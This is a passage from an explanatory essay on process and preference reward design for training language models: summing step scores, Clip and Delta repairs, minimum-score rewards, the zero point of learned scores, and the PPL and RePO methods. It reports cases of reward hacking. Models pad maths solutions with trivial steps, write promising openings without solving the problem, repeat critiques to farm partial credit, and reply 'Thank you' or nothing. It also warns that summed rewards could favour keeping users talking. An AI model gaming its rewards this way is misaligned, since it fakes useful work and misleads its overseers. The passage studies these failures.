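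*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of summing, because it kept the same process reward model and changed only how the learner combined the scores. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and average accuracy fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80. The model wrote opening remarks about how to approach the problem, which scored well, and never solved it. The robot that turned round at the door failed in a similar way, but a model can fail like this without looping, by stopping before the risky part of the solution.

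Other cases look similar but have different causes. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) based 40% of the reward on the fraction of steps that were correct and the rest on a verdict on the whole solution. The model split simple operations into many small steps. If three steps out of four are correct, the fraction is 0.75, but adding eight trivial correct steps raises it to 11 out of 12, or about 0.92. The fraction can't exceed 1 however many steps the model adds, so this is not a positive circuit. A second formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so the model put its whole solution into one step.

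In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques was rewarded for matching human ones. It also began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for correct outcomes fell. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that models "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps, and subtracts 0.3 when a solution loops without reaching the answer. Rewarding answers can also lead to repetition. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the answer checker accepted some long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

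### Three repairs

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists as remedies for padding. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and turns any positive result into 0. Most good steps then get a reward of 0 and poor ones get a negative reward, so adding empty steps no longer raises the total. However, the learner can't tell a good step from a very good one. Because no step's reward can exceed 0, Clip could also favour solutions that end early, and only the reward for a correct answer counteracts this.

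*Delta* rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets only the reward for the answer. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the step rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. The sum of the step rewards from any step onward equals that step's score, so it is 0.9 from the first step and 0.8 from the second. Ngo's conversion of approval into reward works nearly the same way.

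Together, the two repairs brought accuracy to 31.4%, less than a point above training on answers alone. On the same benchmark, the accuracy of the strongest model Gao and colleagues tested went from 83.30% before training to 83.38% after. In these experiments, the repairs mainly prevented damage, and the step scores contributed little.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is worth only as much as its worst step. Repeating a good step therefore can't raise the solution's value. When training included no answer checking, the model's scores on five benchmarks averaged 48.3% (Cheng and colleagues give the average as 49.3%), the same as for a model trained on answers alone. Checking answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, although nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark.

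Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the model trained only on step scores began giving replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it rated these openings highly even though nothing followed. Taking the minimum doesn't penalize this either, because a very short reply has few chances to include a bad step.

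Rahman and colleagues got their best result by using step labels to filter rewards and penalties. The verdict on a whole solution determined whether it earned a reward or a penalty, but they applied a reward only to steps marked correct and a penalty only to steps marked incorrect. This method averaged 44.0% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Without a penalty on extra steps, however, it also led to padded solutions.

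### Where does zero lie?

A designer who learns scores from comparisons may not know which score should count as zero. The summed-reward model of preferences uses only the difference between two clips' totals, so if the clips are equally long, adding 5 to every step's score leaves every prediction unchanged. The designer therefore can't tell from the data whether an average step deserves +5 or −5, but the sign affects whether a learner that maximizes the summed scores will try to end the task.

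Knox and colleagues proved that summing the scores is safe if the best action in every state scores 0. They also tested what happens when that condition fails. They generated preferences from regret, learned scores from them and compared two agents. One took the highest-scoring action in each state, and the other treated the scores as rewards and maximized their undiscounted sum. They predicted that the second agent would never finish if some loop had a positive total, and would always finish if every loop had a negative total. Either behavior could help or hurt, depending on whether the task should end.

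They ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid worlds, varying the number of preferences, the length of the clips and the noise in the choices. The two agents performed differently in only 75 tests. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal. So mistaking advantage for reward was usually harmless in these tasks.

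When Knox and colleagues subtracted the best score in each state from all the scores there, the difference between the agents disappeared. They advise against doing this in practice, because if the scores really are rewards, the subtraction can change which policy is best. They prefer to let clips run past the end of the task, with a score of 0 for each step after it, so that comparisons contain evidence about where zero lies. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0 ($p < 10^{-7}$), though not all the way.

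Mistaking advantage for reward also had a benefit. A standard reinforcement learning agent learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the task's true reward, because the advantages immediately indicated which actions were good. But a program generated all the preferences in these experiments using the regret model, so the experiments show what would follow if people judged by regret, without testing whether people do.

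### A reply as a single step

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to the fine-tuning of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Sparrow. Raters compare replies, a model learns to score them, and training raises the score of each reply separately. Although the conversation may continue for many turns, the learner ignores the scores of later replies, so its discount factor is 0. If the scores are rewards, this choice needs a justification, and Knox and colleagues found none.

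If the scores are optimal advantages, the learner only has to choose the best reply, and this needs no justification. A rater who prefers a reply because it will lead to a better conversation has already taken the later turns into account. This is TAMER's argument with a whole reply as the action, and writing the reply one token at a time is just how the model carries out that action.

The new interpretation does not change the code, and Knox and colleagues did not test it on a language model. It assumes that raters think about where a conversation is going, and nobody measured whether they did in these systems. Developers who want to train on whole conversations still face a risk. If a typical reply scores above zero, longer conversations will tend to have higher total scores, so training to maximize the total rewards the model for keeping the user talking.

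### Making feedback relative to behaviour

Regret, as Knox and colleagues define it, assumes perfect behaviour after the action. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption misleads a learner when the clips come from imperfect agents. Suppose one dog starts along the short way but always lies down halfway, while another takes the long way and arrives. A person may well prefer the second dog's clip. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour after the first step will then conclude that the short way is worse.

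Cho and colleagues attach a label to each clip that identifies the policy $\pi$ behind it, and change the score of an action from $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ to

$$Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The learner can then blame the dog's habit of lying down. In their framework, which favours slightly random policies, the new score equals

$$\alpha\big[\log \pi^*(a|s) - \bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much randomness the framework favours, and $\bar D$ is the total departure of $\pi$ from the best policy $\pi^*$ after the action, with later departures counting for less. The learner uses its own policy in place of $\pi^*$. Training makes the preferred actions more likely, as earlier methods did. It also moves the learner towards the later behaviour of the policy behind the preferred clip and away from the later behaviour of the policy behind the rejected clip.

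Cho and colleagues tested the method, called PPL, on six simulated robot-arm tasks and compared it mainly with CPL, a similar method without policy labels. When the clips came from policies of similar skill and each clip appeared in only one comparison, PPL succeeded in 71.7% of attempts on average and CPL in 51.1%. When the clips came from a mix of policies with success rates of 20% and 50%, PPL averaged 66.2% and CPL 40.4%. A larger system, which learned a reward function before learning a policy, averaged 68.7% in the first test and 57.8% in the second, and did better than PPL at opening a door in both.

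PPL therefore already led CPL by about 21 points before the researchers mixed policies, and mixing added only about 5. Most of the gain may come from the extra term's general effect on training. Another test better supports the labels themselves. When Cho and colleagues replaced them with a guess that each policy always took the actions in its clip, performance fell slightly on the uniform data and substantially on the mixed data.

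Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to text and called it RePO. They start from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. DPO scores a piece of text $o_t$ by how much more likely the learner $\pi_\theta$ is to write it than a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. RePO adds the average of a similar comparison over the rest of the reply:

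$$\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t)} + \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{t+l})}{\mu(o_{t+l})}\right]$$

$T$ is the length of the reply and $\mu$ is the model that wrote it. Each probability also depends on the text so far. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on two tests of reply quality and two sets of maths problems. KTO is a rival method that learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels.

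| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.9 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| KTO | 52.3 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 55.1 | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 |
| RePO without $\mu$ | 51.7 | 59.9 | 91.1 | 65.7 |

RePO clearly beat DPO, but KTO did better than RePO on three of the four tests without using information about who wrote each reply. RePO also did about as well when Kim and colleagues left out the writer's probabilities. The results favour the new objective over DPO, but there is little evidence that knowledge of the writer's behaviour produced the gain.

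Both groups used preferences from programs, AI judges or answer checks. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research to argue that people judge partial work by imagining how it will continue, but their experiments did not test whether raters do this.

COACH judges an action against the learner's usual behaviour, whereas PPL and RePO judge it against the best policy and use the learner's usual behaviour to determine what follows the action. At the dog's junction, no choices follow the first step, so PPL scores the long way −1 whatever the dog usually does. PPL would therefore not predict the praise that MacGlashan and colleagues' trainers gave to improving dogs.

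### Keeping old scores

How long a stored score remains valid depends on what it measures. $Q^*$ and $A^*$ refer to the best policy, so they don't change as the learner improves. Progress measured with a fixed prover doesn't change either, although it may become less informative once the learner surpasses the prover. A score that measures improvement over the learner's current policy goes out of date as that policy changes.

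A learner could make such scores usable by storing the value of its habits with each one. In the earlier example, the dog stored +2 for the long way and later 0 for the short way, and returned to the worse route. Its habit was worth 1 when it received the +2, so the long way is worth 3. Its habit was worth 4 when it received the 0, so the short way is worth 4. With the habit values stored, the dog could have compared 3 with 4 and chosen correctly. In practice, the learner would have to estimate those values, and the trainer would have to judge them accurately.

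The standard guarantees for reward shaping offer little help here. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, they cover shaping signals that stay fixed, and it is still unknown how quickly a signal can change without destabilizing the learner.

### From maths problems to long tasks

Most of the measurements come from grid worlds, short robot tasks and maths problems. The table separates these measurements from derived results and from the assumptions designers would have to make in tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps.

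| Design choice | Derived | Measured | Conjecture for long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare step scores one at a time | Overrating all the options at a step equally does no harm | Live trainers taught short routes and simple robot skills | Overseers can still rank steps whose results are far off |
| Sum step scores | Any positive score for an empty step rewards padding | A small model padded its maths solutions | Agents will pad long projects with steps that look like work |
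| Set the best step's score to 0 | Summing and comparing lead to the same choices | The two agreed in 90 grid worlds | Learned scores can stay close enough to 0 |
| Store the policy with each score | Improvement scores from different times become comparable | A related method helped in six robot-arm tasks with programmed preferences | The method will work with people's feedback on an agent that keeps changing |

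Errors in the zero point matter more in longer episodes. If success is worth 1 and an empty step scores 0.01 too high, ten such steps add 0.1 to the total, but a thousand add 10. Comparing scores one step at a time avoids this build-up, but the learner will still choose an empty step that scores higher than a useful one.

Progress also becomes harder to measure as tasks get longer. Completing a maths solution eight times to label one step is quick, but doing the same for a day-long project would take up to eight days of work per step. Designers of long tasks would probably have to use forecasts by people or models instead, and the step rewards would then depend on the quality of those forecasts.
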